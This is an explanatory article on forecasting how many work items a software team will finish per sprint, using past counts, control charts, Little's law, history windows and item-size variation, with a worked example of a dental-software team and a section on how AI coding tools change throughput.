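This method also works for sprints of different lengths. If a holiday cuts a ten-day sprint to nine working days, the team can add 0.9 to b instead of 1. *A Classification of Observation-Driven State-Space Count Models for Panel Data* (2023) describes a general version in which known influences can differ in every period.

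The method's main weakness is the Poisson assumption. Uncertainty about the rate adds 25% to the variance after three sprints, but only 9% after ten. By then, the bigger problem is that the Poisson distribution is probably too wide for the dental team. It would be too narrow for a team with a dispersion index well above 1. More sprints won't fix either problem, because they only reduce uncertainty about the rate.

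### A team with no history

A new team has to start from a guessed range, and Magennis recommends making it wide and replacing it with real counts as they arrive. His forecasting spreadsheet takes a low and a high guess, and in one example he enters one and five items per week. If a team treats each whole number in that range as equally likely and draws one for each of two weeks, it has an 88% chance of finishing at least four items and a 76% chance of finishing at least five, so its first 85% forecast would be four items.

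A team can also start the gamma method from a range. The dental team's starting belief of eight items in one sprint puts about 90% of its probability on averages between 4 and 13, so a team that would guess roughly that range can use the same settings. The guess then gradually loses influence, with a quarter of the weight in the average after three sprints and an eleventh after ten. Magennis switches from the guess to the data more abruptly, because he considers a guess better than data when there are fewer than three samples. The gradual version seems better for a team with three or four sprints, whose data are informative but easily misleading.

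### When old sprints stop helping

More history makes the average more precise only if the old sprints resemble the new ones, and a team's rate can change for many reasons, such as a colleague leaving. Magennis ranks stale data as the second most common reason that forecasts fail, after a wrong start date. He tells teams to keep only their latest seven to fifteen samples, and prefers that they type the numbers in by hand, because a tool connected to the team's records would fetch the whole history. ActionableAgile, for example, uses all the history loaded into it unless the user picks a narrower period, according to 55 Degrees.

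The trade-off can be calculated. Suppose a team has p recent sprints and q older ones, and its true average changed by d items in between. Including the older sprints makes its estimate of the current average more accurate, in terms of expected squared error, as long as d is smaller than

s × √(1/p + 1/q)

where s is the standard deviation from sprint to sprint. For the dental team's latest five and earliest five sprints, this comes to about 1.3 items. A change of one item would therefore be no reason to drop the older half, but a change of two would. With ten recent and ten older sprints the threshold falls to 0.9, so a team with plenty of recent data can afford to be stricter about old data.

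But the team doesn't know d. The dental team averaged 8.0 items in its first five sprints and 7.0 in its last five, a drop that could easily be chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe permutation tests, which check such a difference by comparing it with the differences that other orderings of the same data would give. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten counts into a first and a second five, 144 (57%) produce a gap of at least one item. However, the test would miss many real changes, because the two averages would have to be as far apart as 9 and 6 for the share to fall below the usual 5%. With ten sprints, the departure of two people in May is better evidence of a change than the counts are.

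There are three common ways to limit the history window:

- **A fixed window** starts at a chosen point, such as the day the current team formed, and grows from there.
- **A rolling window** keeps the latest sprints, say ten, and drops the oldest whenever a new one ends.
- **Declining weights** keep every sprint but count each one somewhat less than the sprint after it.

A fixed window suits a team that knows when it changed, because the team can discard all earlier sprints, but it doesn't protect against slow drift. A rolling window does, though its forecast can jump when an old sprint drops out, even if nothing about the team has just changed. If the dental team kept only five sprints, its poor eighth sprint would hold the forecast at four until three more sprints had passed, and would then drop out.

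Giving older sprints gradually less weight avoids that jump. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) analyses weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step into the past. It finds that the forecast loses little reliability if drift is slow or if many observations have come in since the last sudden change. Soon after a sudden change, the old data still carry too much weight. With a factor of 0.9, the older five of ten sprints carry 37% of the total weight, compared with 50% when all ten count equally.

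The cost of weighting is a smaller effective sample, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that weights do no harm to average reliability when nothing has changed, but make individual forecasts much more erratic if the effective sample is small. The dental team's direct counts show how this plays out:

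| History used | Effective number of sprints | Chance of at least 5 | 85% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, equal weights | 10 | 90% | 5 |
| Latest five, equal weights | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| All ten, factor 0.9 | 9.2 | 87.6% | 5 |
| All ten, factor 0.8 | 7.3 | 85.7% | 5 |
| All ten, factor 0.7 | 5.4 | 84.9% | 4 |

The forecasts are lower only because the one sprint of four items happens to be recent. The team loses less than one sprint's worth of information with a factor of 0.9, but almost half of its information with 0.7.

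The gamma method can also give older sprints less weight. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) uses a discount factor to remove a constant share of the accumulated information before each new count arrives. For a sprint forecast, this means multiplying a and b by the factor. With a factor of 0.9, the dental team's b before its eleventh sprint is about 6 instead of 11. The average hardly changes, and the chance of finishing at least five items falls from 86% to 85%.

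For most teams, the sprints since the last known change, up to perhaps fifteen or twenty, are probably enough. A fixed window like this is easy to explain, and with so few counts, the choice of a weighting factor can change the forecast more than any real drift does.

### How the rules of thumb compare

Practitioners usually give a single number of samples. Magennis's *Agile Software Development*, a collection of interactive notebooks, includes one called "How Many Samples Do I Need?". In slides for a forecasting workshop, Magennis answers with the range formula, (n − 1)/(n + 1), and tabulates it for two to thirty samples. Participants test it by rolling numbers from 1 to 100 and tracking how quickly the gap between their lowest and highest rolls grows.

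The slides state the formula for a uniform distribution without duplicates, a stricter assumption than the formula needs. Cook (2014) also assumes a uniform distribution in *sample range*, a blog post prompted by his work with Magennis's firm. He had derived the formula from the properties of that distribution in an earlier post, and a reader replied that the argument from equally likely orders gives the same result for any distribution without ties.

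Magennis's advice to use seven to fifteen samples fits the derivation well. Seven is one more than an 85% forecast needs, and with fifteen the next count falls within the past range 88% of the time. A team that wanted 95% forecasts would need more than fifteen. A contributor to a Scrum.org forum in 2021 suggested starting at eleven, but the range formula gives 83% for eleven samples and 82% for ten, so eleven is not a special threshold.

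Other figures are higher. Chi2Fit needs fifteen to fifty data points, and *An analysis of Monte Carlo simulations for forecasting software projects* (2021) found better accuracy with twenty or more. These numbers mean little without a unit, because for the dental team twenty working days cover two sprints, twenty weeks cover ten, and fifty sprints would take almost two years.

Some rules also answer a different question from the one a team is asking. Cook found that it takes sixteen or seventeen samples for the sample range to have an even chance of covering 90% of the full range. Entropic Thoughts' *Wilks’ Tolerance Intervals* explains a stricter standard, which would require 46 sprints for a team to be 95% sure that its past range covers at least 90% of all possible outcomes. At the other extreme, *what can you do with barely any data* shows that the range of n samples contains the median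 with probability 1 − (1/2)^(n − 1). For five sprints that is 94%, but the chance that the same range contains the next sprint's count may be only 67%.

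## What must stay the same for past sprints to predict the next one?

Forecasting from past counts means assuming that the next sprint will resemble earlier ones. This only works while the team finishes items at a roughly steady rate, which usually requires the same people, the same counting rules, a similar share of unplanned work and enough items ready to start. A team that resamples days or weeks also assumes that each period's count is independent of the one before. Kudinov (2019), in *Metrics*, warns that no forecasting technique, however sophisticated, gives good results in an unstable system. No team is perfectly stable, though, so each team has to judge which changes are large enough to matter.

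### People, rules and the supply of work

If two of the dental team's six members leave, cutting the forecast by a third is a reasonable first guess, but the real loss depends on who they are. If one of them did all the testing, code would pile up waiting for a tester and the count could fall much further. Vacanti and Vallet describe a similar imbalance in *Actionable Metrics at Siemens Health Services*. Managers planned to add two programmers to handle a large increase in one team's work, but a simulation pointed to adding a tester instead, which Vacanti and Vallet say proved right. After a change this large, the dental team should start a new history window. It can use the gamma method again, with a starting belief of five items in one sprint, two thirds of its old average.

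A change in the counting rules can make the forecast wrong even if the work stays the same. If the dental team adopted the second, looser set of rules for its board in sprint 11 and kept its old counts, its forecast would probably be too low. The switch would also leave out two stories that had passed review but were still waiting for release when sprint 10 ended, because the old rules count stories at release and the new ones count them when they pass review. The team can avoid both problems by recounting its past sprints from the board's history. If that history is incomplete, it can start a new record instead. The business website Commoncog gives similar advice for charts, with the example of a doctor who must plot two sets of readings separately because they come from different systems of causes.

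Unplanned work can displace planned work without changing the total number of items finished. Two of the eight items in sprint 10 were bug fixes. If a faulty release brings in five urgent bugs next time, the team may still finish eight items, but only three will be stories the product owner had planned. A team whose bug load varies can count planned and unplanned items separately and forecast only the planned ones. Work that never gets a card, such as phone calls from the clinics, does lower the total. Magennis argues that such work does the most harm in a team that is already fully loaded, where a small amount of extra work can make items take many times longer. He considers teams that include an organisation's experts the hardest to forecast, because other people keep pulling the experts away.

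The forecast also assumes that the team's capacity, not the supply of work, limits how many items it finishes. If the dental team has only six items ready to start, it can't finish seven, whatever its record, so it can cap every simulated total at six. A shortage of work can also distort the history. A team that plans eight items and stops when they are done will record eight even in a sprint when it could have finished ten. The dental team's three counts of exactly eight might partly reflect this, so it would help to mark each sprint in which the team ran out of work.

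Waiting for other teams has much the same effect as an empty backlog. Magennis calculates that each dependency halves the chance of delivering on time, so a feature that passes through seven teams has one chance in 128. This assumes that every team is late half the time and that the delays are unrelated, so the figure is only an illustration. A team can reduce the risk by not counting an item as ready until the other team has delivered its part.

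A change in the mix of item sizes can also change the rate, even when everything else stays the same.

### Little's law and a steady flow of work

Little's law connects three of the flow metrics through their averages:

average cycle time = average work in progress / average throughput

In Vacanti's example, a process with 20 items in progress and an average cycle time of five days finishes four items a day. The dental team finishes 0.75 items per working day. If it has six items in progress on average, its average cycle time should be eight working days.

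Little's Law describes a period that has already ended. Vacanti and Vallet give the example of a team that averaged 12 items in progress and finished four a week for six months, with an average cycle time of three weeks. If the team now wants a cycle time of two weeks, cutting its work in progress to eight will be enough only if it still finishes four items a week. If it finished three a week instead, the average cycle time would be about 2.7 weeks. Fixing one of the formula's three quantities leaves the other two free to change, so a team can't work out how many items it will finish next sprint from the number of cards on its board.

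Vacanti and Vallet list five conditions for this form of the law:

- On average, the team starts items as fast as it finishes them.
- Every item that the team starts eventually finishes and leaves the process.
- Work in progress is roughly the same at the start and end of the period.
- The average age of the work in progress is neither growing nor shrinking.
- All the quantities use consistent units.

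The conditions don't require items to be the same size. They also don't require throughput to follow any particular distribution.

Xebia disputes part of this list, arguing that the law holds over a finite period without stability and that items growing older is not a problem. The two positions are compatible if they measure waiting time differently. Suppose a team starts ten items at once on an empty board, finishes five of them after five days, and still has the other five open after ten days. It has averaged 7.5 items in progress and finished half an item a day, so the formula gives a cycle time of 15 days, but the finished items took five days each. The law holds if the team includes the time spent so far on the unfinished items and divides work in progress by the one item a day that it started. The average wait and the formula's result are then both 7.5 days. Most teams calculate cycle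 time from finished items only, so the conditions matter for them.

Vacanti and Vallet recommend basing a team's working policies on these conditions, because they believe a team that follows them will become more predictable. For the dental team, this would mean starting a new item only after finishing one, removing abandoned work from the board, and dealing with the oldest cards first. *Little's Law for Professional Scrum with Kanban* describes managers who instead start more work when items take too long. Their teams may finish the usual number of items for a while, even as half-finished work accumulates. If the number of cards in progress rises, a team can therefore spot trouble before it starts finishing fewer items.

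### Limiting work in progress at Siemens

Siemens Health Services, which makes software for hospitals, tested this advice on 15 teams. The teams worked in 30-day sprints and measured velocity. When something blocked a story, they often started another so they could claim the points they had committed to. In the last release before the change, half of the stories were finished within 21 days of being started and 85% within 71 days, and cycle times grew longer as the release went on.

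The 15 teams, based in Pennsylvania, New York and Kolkata, began their first Kanban release in April 2012. Teams and managers resisted limits on work in progress, so the company delayed them, and cycle times again grew longer. Cycle times stopped growing almost as soon as the limits took effect, in early September according to Vacanti and Vallet. The 85th percentile of cycle time was 43 days for the whole release and about 41 days once the limits were in place. It stayed near 41 days in the second release, from March to September 2013, when the teams finished 33% more stories than in the first.

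This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Siemens also standardised its workflow and improved its automated testing. One author was from a Kanban firm and the other from Siemens, so neither was a neutral observer. The timing is the best evidence that the limits themselves helped, because the teams had already used the new boards for months while cycle times kept growing.

The case shows that cycle times became steadier, but without counts for each sprint, it can't show whether throughput also varied less. Because of the 33% increase, a forecast based on the first release's counts would probably have been too low for the second. Limiting work in progress may make a team easier to forecast in the long run, but at first it can make the team's history out of date.

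### Trends, seasons and one-off causes

A chart of the running total can hide an unstable rate. Magennis plotted the total number of items finished by 100 teams in one software organisation from the start of 2012. Output collapsed every December, but the line rose so smoothly that some people in his audience thought the system would be easy to forecast. A running total can't go down, so a few weeks with almost no finished work add only a short, nearly flat stretch, which is hard to see after several years of work.

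Only 3% or 4% of the staff were on holiday during these collapses. The organisation cancelled any leave that people had not used by the end of the calendar year, so the busiest specialists, who had been unable to take theirs earlier, took it then. While they were away, the teams that depended on them could finish almost nothing. No burst of delayed work followed. Magennis suggests making leave expire on the anniversary of each person's joining date, which would spread the absences over the year.

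He divides the changes in a series into three kinds. A trend is a long-term rise or fall, a seasonal pattern repeats at predictable times, and a special cause is a one-off event such as a blizzard. Trends matter most in long forecasts, while seasonal patterns and special causes matter more in short ones. If the dental team's average were rising by 10% a year, it would gain only about 0.03 items per sprint. In a December like the one at Magennis's organisation, the team could lose most of a sprint's work.

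Ten two-week sprints cover only 20 weeks, so the dental team's record may not include a December. The team can look up its count from the previous December, check who will be away, and adjust the number of working days. If a team counts released items and the only person who can release software is on leave, the forecast should be close to zero.

A team may consider deleting a bad sprint from its data if the cause was a one-off. The dental team finished nothing in the first week of sprint 8 and only four items in the whole sprint. Suppose its hosting provider had an outage that week. For control charts (plots for detecting changes in a process), *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* advises removing a point if an investigation finds its cause and that cause can be prevented in future. Without sprint 8, the dental team would have finished at least six items in eight of nine sprints,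 or 89%, so its 85% forecast would rise from five items to six.

The dental team should keep sprint 8 in its data unless it has a specific reason to think that disruptions as large as that sprint's have become less likely. Even if the team has changed its hosting provider, it could still lose a week to illness or a failed test server. If a team deletes every bad sprint it can explain, its forecasts will ignore the risk of another one.

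### Detecting a change with a control chart

A control chart plots results in time order, with limits above and below their average. For single observations, such as one count per sprint, NIST's *Individuals Control Charts* measures variation by the moving range, the absolute difference between each value and the one before it. 55 Degrees' *Process Behavior Chart* calculates the limits as

average ± 2.66 × average moving range

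If the values are independent and follow a normal distribution, these limits are about three standard deviations from the average. The moving range is useful because a single jump in the team's rate affects only one of the differences. The same jump would increase the standard deviation of the whole record, so limits based on that standard deviation would be wider and could hide the change.

A point outside the limits signals a change. So does a run of at least eight points on the same side of the average, a test 55 Degrees recommends for detecting small, sustained shifts. Its page covers cycle times, but the calculation works the same way for sprint counts.

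The dental team's nine moving ranges are 2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 2, 4, 5 and 1, and their average is about 3.2. The limits are therefore 7.5 ± 8.6, or about −1 and 16. All ten counts fall inside them, but so would a sprint with no finished items. The limits are wide partly because good and bad sprints tended to alternate, which made the ranges large. Limits based on three ordinary standard deviations would be about 1.3 and 13.7, so a sprint with one item or none would count as a signal. Either way, a chart without signals is weak evidence that a small team is stable.

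The run rule can detect smaller changes, but it needs at least eight sprints, or sixteen weeks. If the team's true average fell from 7.5 items to 5.5 and its counts followed a Poisson distribution, each new sprint would have an 81% chance of falling below the old average, and a run of eight would take about 23 sprints on average. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows a similar delay with simulated data. The mean rises from 50 to 56.5, but every point stays inside the limits, and even with extra rules the chart gives no signal until the seventh point in a row above the centre line. Charts of a weighted average that favours recent results can detect small shifts sooner.

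The limits should also stay fixed while the team watches for a change. *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, from the statistical software company JMP, warns that recalculating them after every observation can hide a shift indefinitely, because each new value moves the limits towards the new level. JMP says fixed limits can reveal a shift of 1.5 standard deviations within about five samples. That probably assumes extra run rules, because a single point would take about 15 samples on average to fall outside the limits. The dental team could set its limits from its first ten sprints and recalculate them only after a signal or a known change.

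### When one day's count affects the next

A team can have a stable rate and still get a misleading forecast from resampling if its days are related. Suppose the counts on adjacent days have a correlation of r, while days further apart are unrelated. If the variance of one day's count is v, the variance of a ten-day total is

10v + 2 × 9 × r × v = 10v × (1 + 1.8r)

The second term appears because ten days contain nine adjacent pairs, and each pair's covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum. Resampling days independently breaks up these pairs, so it gives a variance of only 10v.

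If r is 0.3, the true variance is 1.54 times as large as daily resampling suggests, and the standard deviation is about 24% larger. A positive correlation can occur when a broken test server or an illness slows the team for several days in a row. If r is −0.3, the variance is 0.46 times as large as resampling suggests, and the standard deviation is about 32% smaller. The correlation could be negative if finishing several items one day leaves fewer close to completion for the next.

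The effect on an 85% forecast can be small. For example, daily resampling might give a team an average of 7.5 items per sprint, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Using a normal approximation, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the team's chance of finishing at least five items from about 93% to 89%, so the forecast would still be five. A correlation of −0.3 would raise its chance of finishing at least six from about 84% to 93%, so the forecast could rise from five to six.

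An end-of-sprint rush causes a different problem, because the team consistently finishes more on the last days than on earlier ones. At Siemens, the last week of every sprint was a "mad rush" to claim as many points as possible. In an extreme case, a team might finish nothing for the first nine days of every sprint and eight items on the tenth, so its total would always be eight. Daily resampling ignores where each day falls in the sprint, so it would give this team a 35% chance of finishing nothing.

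The dental team has a milder version of this pattern. It averaged 2.8 items in the first week of a sprint and 4.7 in the second. Sprints with a good first week also tended to have a good second week, with a correlation of about 0.8. Weekly resampling does not preserve either pattern. Mixing first and second weeks makes the forecast too wide, and breaking up the related pairs makes it too narrow. These errors almost cancel for this team, so weekly resampling gave nearly the same forecast as counting sprints.

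Correcting only one of these errors can make the forecast worse. If the team forecast by drawing one first week and one second week at random, it would estimate an 87% chance of finishing at least six items, so its 85% forecast would be six. But it finished at least six in only eight of ten sprints. The method accounts for the difference between first and second weeks but still assumes that a bad first week is unrelated to a bad second one.

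Resampling in blocks avoids this by drawing runs of consecutive days and keeping their order. The blocks should be long enough to include most of the dependence between days. For a two-week sprint, the natural block is a whole past sprint, which preserves both the final rush and the link between weeks. Drawing one such block is the same as using the totals from past sprints directly. This leaves fewer separate observations, because 100 working days contain only ten full sprints.

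The pattern also affects forecasts made halfway through a sprint. After the team finished two items in the first week of sprint 11, drawing from all twenty weeks gave a forecast of five. But only the second week remained, and the team had finished at least four items in each of its ten past second weeks. Drawing from those weeks alone raises the forecast to six.

The counts of successive sprints can also be negatively correlated, because an item that slips past the end of one sprint lowers that sprint's count and raises the next. The correlation is about −0.4 for the dental team, but over only ten sprints that could easily be chance. If it is real, two-sprint totals vary less than independent draws suggest, and the earlier two-sprint forecast of twelve items is probably too cautious. Once a team has enough sprints, it can check this by drawing pairs of consecutive sprints instead of single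 ones.

### AI coding tools and older data

AI coding tools are now a common reason for a team's rate to change. Most studies measure their effect in pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. One work item can involve several pull requests, so more pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished items.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured an outcome closer to a sprint count, the number of issues resolved in the work-tracking tool Jira. They used data from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents, which can complete coding tasks with some independence, raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of issues resolved showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that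 the issues had become larger. They attribute the gap to code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

Other studies also find that finished work increases less than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that the tools together raised commits, or saved code changes, by 180% but releases by only 30%. Dubach cites a 2025 Faros AI analysis of 1,255 teams, in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. That comparison is weaker evidence that AI caused the increases, because teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

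The size and timing of the change also vary. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, found that pull requests rose by a median of about 8% between November 2024 and February 2026, but by about 44% at the 90th percentile. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company, whose pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some earlier studies instead found large initial gains that faded after a few months.

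A team therefore shouldn't multiply its old counts by a published percentage. It should record when it adopted the tools and keep its older sprints until its own results show a substantial change. For the dental team, a 12% increase would be about 0.9 items per sprint. With five sprints before adoption and five after, that is less than the 1.3-item change at which the older data start to make the forecast worse. If the team's count doubled, it should drop the older sprints once it had about six new ones.

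Even a rolling average lags behind gradual change. If the dental team's count grew as quickly as pull requests did in the study by He and colleagues, it would rise by about 3% per sprint after the initial jump. The average of the last ten sprints would then be about 15% too low as a forecast for the next sprint, and the average of the last six would be about 10% too low.

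## What happens when work items differ in size?

A team can forecast from its past counts even when items differ in size, because those counts already reflect its mix of small and large items. But the mix has to stay roughly the same. If the next sprint contains more large items than usual, the team will probably finish fewer items than forecast, and it can't predict this shortfall from its past counts.

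### The disagreement over item size

Vacanti and Vallet's conditions for Little's law don't require items to be the same size, and many people who forecast from counts don't think they need to be. *Create faster and more accurate forecasts using probabilities*, an article on Scrum.org, says that varied work widens the range of outcomes, but that the forecast will reflect this variety if the past data do. It advises caution only when the team or its work materially changes.

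Others set a stricter condition. In *From Story Points to Reliable Planning*, a4al6a asks for items whose sizes are within the same order of magnitude. Counting then works for a team whose items mostly take one to three days, but not for a backlog that mixes half-day tasks with three-week epics. *Sprint planning*, a forecasting tool's guide, recommends counting tasks only when they are roughly comparable in scope, as in a queue of bug fixes. LiminalArc (2014) would ideally break all stories down to about the same small size and stop sizing them.

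In VSLive!'s *Estimates Are Lies (And What to Do Instead)*, Benjamin Day says that differences in size don't matter because the throughput data already reflect them. But he later asks for chunks of roughly similar size, because a history that counts a new button colour and a rewritten login system as one item each would be too noisy to be much use.

These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate two effects of size. Differences in size make the counts vary more, and past counts reflect that variation correctly. If the mix of sizes changes, the whole range of likely counts moves up or down, which past counts can't reflect until it has happened.

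### How a stable mix spreads the counts

Suppose a team has T days of effort available in each sprint and works on one item at a time. The effort per item varies randomly, with an average of μ days and a standard deviation of σ days. The ratio c = σ/μ, called the coefficient of variation, is 0 if all items take the same effort and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.

The team finishes m = T/μ items on average. The total effort for m items has a standard deviation of σ√m days, and each extra μ days of effort costs the team about one finished item. Dividing σ√m by μ gives the spread of the count:

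standard deviation of the count ≈ c × √m

The variance is therefore about m × c². This is a standard result in renewal theory, the study of events separated by random intervals, and *Renewal Theory bits and pieces* (Ross, 2005) gives it in this form. For a team that averages eight items, the standard deviation is about 1.4 items if c is 0.5, 2.8 if c is 1, and 4.2 if c is 1.5.

Dividing the variance by the mean leaves c², so under these assumptions the dispersion index depends only on how much the items differ in size. If c is 1, the index is 1, the same as for a Poisson distribution. Real tasks may have a c close to 1. Shape of Code, the blog that published *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), reports that actual task times roughly follow a geometric or negative binomial distribution, and a geometric distribution measured in minutes has a c of almost exactly 1.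 *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) analyses about 10,000 tasks that one software company recorded over ten years. The estimates ranged from under an hour to hundreds of hours, although developers started and finished 51% of the tasks on the same day.

If only size varied, the dental team's index of 0.57 would correspond to a c of about 0.75. Capacity usually varies too. For a team averaging eight items, a 10% variation in capacity from sprint to sprint would add (0.1 × 8)² = 0.64 to the variance. With a c of 0.5, that would raise the standard deviation from 1.4 to about 1.6 items.

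If every item takes between a and b days, c² can't exceed (b − a)²/(4ab). A rule that keeps item sizes within a tenfold range therefore allows a c of up to 1.42, so a team averaging eight items could still have a standard deviation of four. For the same team, keeping items between one and three days limits c to 0.58 and the standard deviation to about 1.6. With half-day tasks and three-week epics, c could reach about 2.6, and a forecast could be almost useless even if the mix never changed.

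### Where the approximation breaks down

Ross suggests treating the count as normally distributed, with this mean and variance, only if the team expects to finish about 30 items or more. Most teams finish far fewer in a sprint, which makes several small errors noticeable.

If the team starts every sprint with a new item, the average number of items it finishes differs from T/μ by about (c² − 1)/2. Here T is the sprint length, μ is the mean time per item, and c is the standard deviation of item times divided by μ. The average is about 0.4 items below T/μ when c is 0.5 and about 0.6 above it when c is 1.5. The difference disappears in the long run if the team carries unfinished work into the next sprint.

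The approximation is also less accurate when people work in parallel. Hautphenne, Kerner and colleagues (2013), in *The Second Order Terms of the Variance Curves for Some Queueing*, give an exact formula for a process whose intervals have a c² of 0.5. For a team that averages eight such items and works on them one at a time, the variance is about 4.1, close to the approximate value of 4. If six people each worked through their own items instead, that small difference would be added once per person, raising the variance to about 4.7 and the standard deviation from 2.0 to 2.2 items.

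In the extreme case where all items are exactly the same size, a team that has capacity for 7.5 items per sprint and carries over unfinished work would alternate between finishing seven and eight. The approximation gives no variation in this case.

A team that knows its item sizes can avoid the approximation. Kaplan (2025) explains in *Notes on Renewal Processes* that at least n events have happened by a given time if and only if the nth event has happened by then. So the chance of finishing at least n items in a sprint of T days is the chance that the first n items together take at most T days.

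### When the mix shifts

Another team has 18 days of effort per sprint. Its small items take one day and its large ones five, and 20% of its items are large. The average effort per item is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 days, so the team finishes about ten items per sprint. The variance of the effort is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 5² − 1.8² = 2.56, so c² is about 0.79 and the standard deviation of the number of items finished is about 2.8.

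Now suppose half of the items are large. The average effort rises to three days per item. The team still has 18 days and works at the same pace, but it finishes about six items, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

The exact chances are easy to calculate if the team starts each sprint with a new item. If k of the first n items are large, those n items take n + 4k days. So the team finishes at least seven items if at most two of the first seven are large.

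| At least | 20% large items | 50% large items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 items | over 99% | 94% |
| 5 items | 99% | 81% |
| 6 items | 98% | 66% |
| 7 items | 85% | 23% |
| 8 items | 80% | 14% |
| 10 items | 68% | 5% |
| 11 items | 32% | under 1% |
| **85% forecast** | **7** | **4** |

If the team used its old history to forecast seven items, its chance of reaching seven would be 23% instead of 85%. A longer history would not help, because every past sprint had the old mix of sizes. The first sprint after the change would probably end with six items or fewer. The team had finished that few in about 15% of its earlier sprints, so it could easily mistake the change for bad luck.

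The table also shows that when counts are small, the chance can fall unevenly from one count to the next. With 20% large items, the chance of finishing at least ten items is 68%, but the chance of finishing at least eleven is 32%. A normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.8 would give 57% and 43%.

Past counts reflect recurring changes in the mix of item sizes. If the share of large items alternated between 10% and 30%, the team's counts would average about 10.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. A forecast from those counts would be right on average, but its range would be wider than necessary, because the product owner can usually tell from the backlog whether the next sprint will have many large items.

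Teams can also create uneven sprints. Cullum, who ran the company in his study with Jones, recalls that developers saved up quick requests and did them together, generally "for an easy win on Fridays". This weekly habit has little effect on two-week totals. If a team saved its small items for a clean-up sprint every quarter, that sprint's count would be of little use in forecasting the others.

AI coding tools could also change the size of items. Shape of Code suggests that developers will put more functionality into each task, so that tasks still take the familiar one, two, four or seven hours. The number of items finished per sprint would then stay about the same, and data from old sprints would remain usable. This is a conjecture, and Chen and Stratton found no such growth in the issues they studied.

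If an earlier period had a similar mix of item sizes, the team can forecast from that period alone. 55 Degrees recommends narrowing the data this way when the "balance of work" has changed. This leaves a smaller sample. If the dental team had only three past sprints with mostly large stories, it would have too few for an 85% forecast, which needs six.

### Splitting items that exceed a size limit

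The most common remedy is to set a maximum size and split anything larger before work starts, which Kanban practitioners call right-sizing. *Right Sizing Is Not the Same as Same Sizing* bases the limit on the team's cycle times. If 80% of a team's items finish within six days, the team should start an item only if it expects to finish it in that time. Smaller items can stay as they are.

Thoughtworks' *How estimating with "story counts" worked for us* describes a team that used a scale of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points and broke down anything above 8. The team's burn-up charts of points and story counts over a three-month release looked so similar that it switched to counting stories. The comparison is weak evidence because burn-up charts show running totals, which hide differences between sprints.

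Some limits on item size are too loose to help much. *Story Points are not the Problem, Velocity is* (2023) suggests refining items until the team feels they are small enough to fit into a sprint, which allows items that take anywhere from an hour to two weeks. Its example forecast gives a 50% probability of finishing at least 30 items and an 85% probability of finishing at least 21. If differences in size caused all of that spread, c would be about 1.6.

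A tighter size limit makes the count steadier for the team with 18 days of effort. Suppose the team splits every five-day item into two items of 2.5 days. With the original mix, it now finishes about 12 items per sprint instead of ten. If half of its original items are large, it finishes about nine instead of six. Moving from the first mix to the second therefore lowers the count by 25% instead of 40%. With the original mix, the standard deviation falls from 2.8 to about 1.6 if the halves are spread at random through the backlog, or to about 2.1 if the team does both halves in a row.

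When capacity is fixed, more uniform items make the sprint count less variable, so *Right Sizing Is Not the Same as Same Sizing* goes too far in rejecting the idea that consistency in size creates predictability. Its better argument is that items a team breaks up artificially to make them uniform can lose their meaning and create unnecessary handoffs. A limit based on cycle time also controls effort only indirectly, because an item that takes six days may need one day of work and spend the other five waiting for review.

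Splitting can add work too. Mountain Goat Software's *Estimates on Split Stories Do Not Need to Equal the Original* warns that a story may grow when a team splits it and estimates the parts again. Suppose each half of a five-day item takes three days instead of 2.5. The team then completes nine of its original items per sprint instead of ten, but its count rises to 10.8. A higher count after splitting therefore doesn't show that the team is faster.

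Jeff Patton & Associates' *How the push to reduce story size pulls us farther from user* adds that small stories require more design up front, because somebody has to work out what to build before dividing it. The article also lists benefits, such as separating what users value from what is merely interesting and making scope easier to cut. A team that already splits stories for these reasons gets a better forecast with little extra work, but splitting them only for the forecast is harder to justify.

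A new size limit also makes past counts too low to forecast from. The team in the example would forecast from counts averaging ten when it now finishes twelve. It should recount its past sprints or start a new record, as it should after any change in its counting rules.

### Why separate histories can mislead

A team could instead keep one history for stories and another for bugs, or one for small items and another for large. ActionableAgile can filter past throughput by item type, which 55 Degrees says lets teams compare "apples to apples". Separate histories work well if different people do each type of work. If the same people do both, the count for one type depends on how much time they spent on the other.

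Separate histories for small and large items give the right forecasts only while the team divides its time between the two types as before. With 20% large items, the 18-day team finishes about eight small and two large items per sprint, so those are the averages in its histories. If the next sprint contained only small items, the team could finish 18, because it would also have the ten days it usually spends on large ones. If the sprint contained only large items, the team could finish between three and four.

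Adding the separate forecasts for large and small items creates another error. A sprint with many large items leaves less time for small ones, so one count tends to be high when the other is low. If a program draws the two counts independently, it will sometimes combine two high counts, which would need far more than 18 days, or two low counts, which would leave people idle. For this team, the total would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 items instead of 2.8. Drawing both counts from the same past sprint avoids the problem, but the total is then the same as if the team had never separated the items by size.

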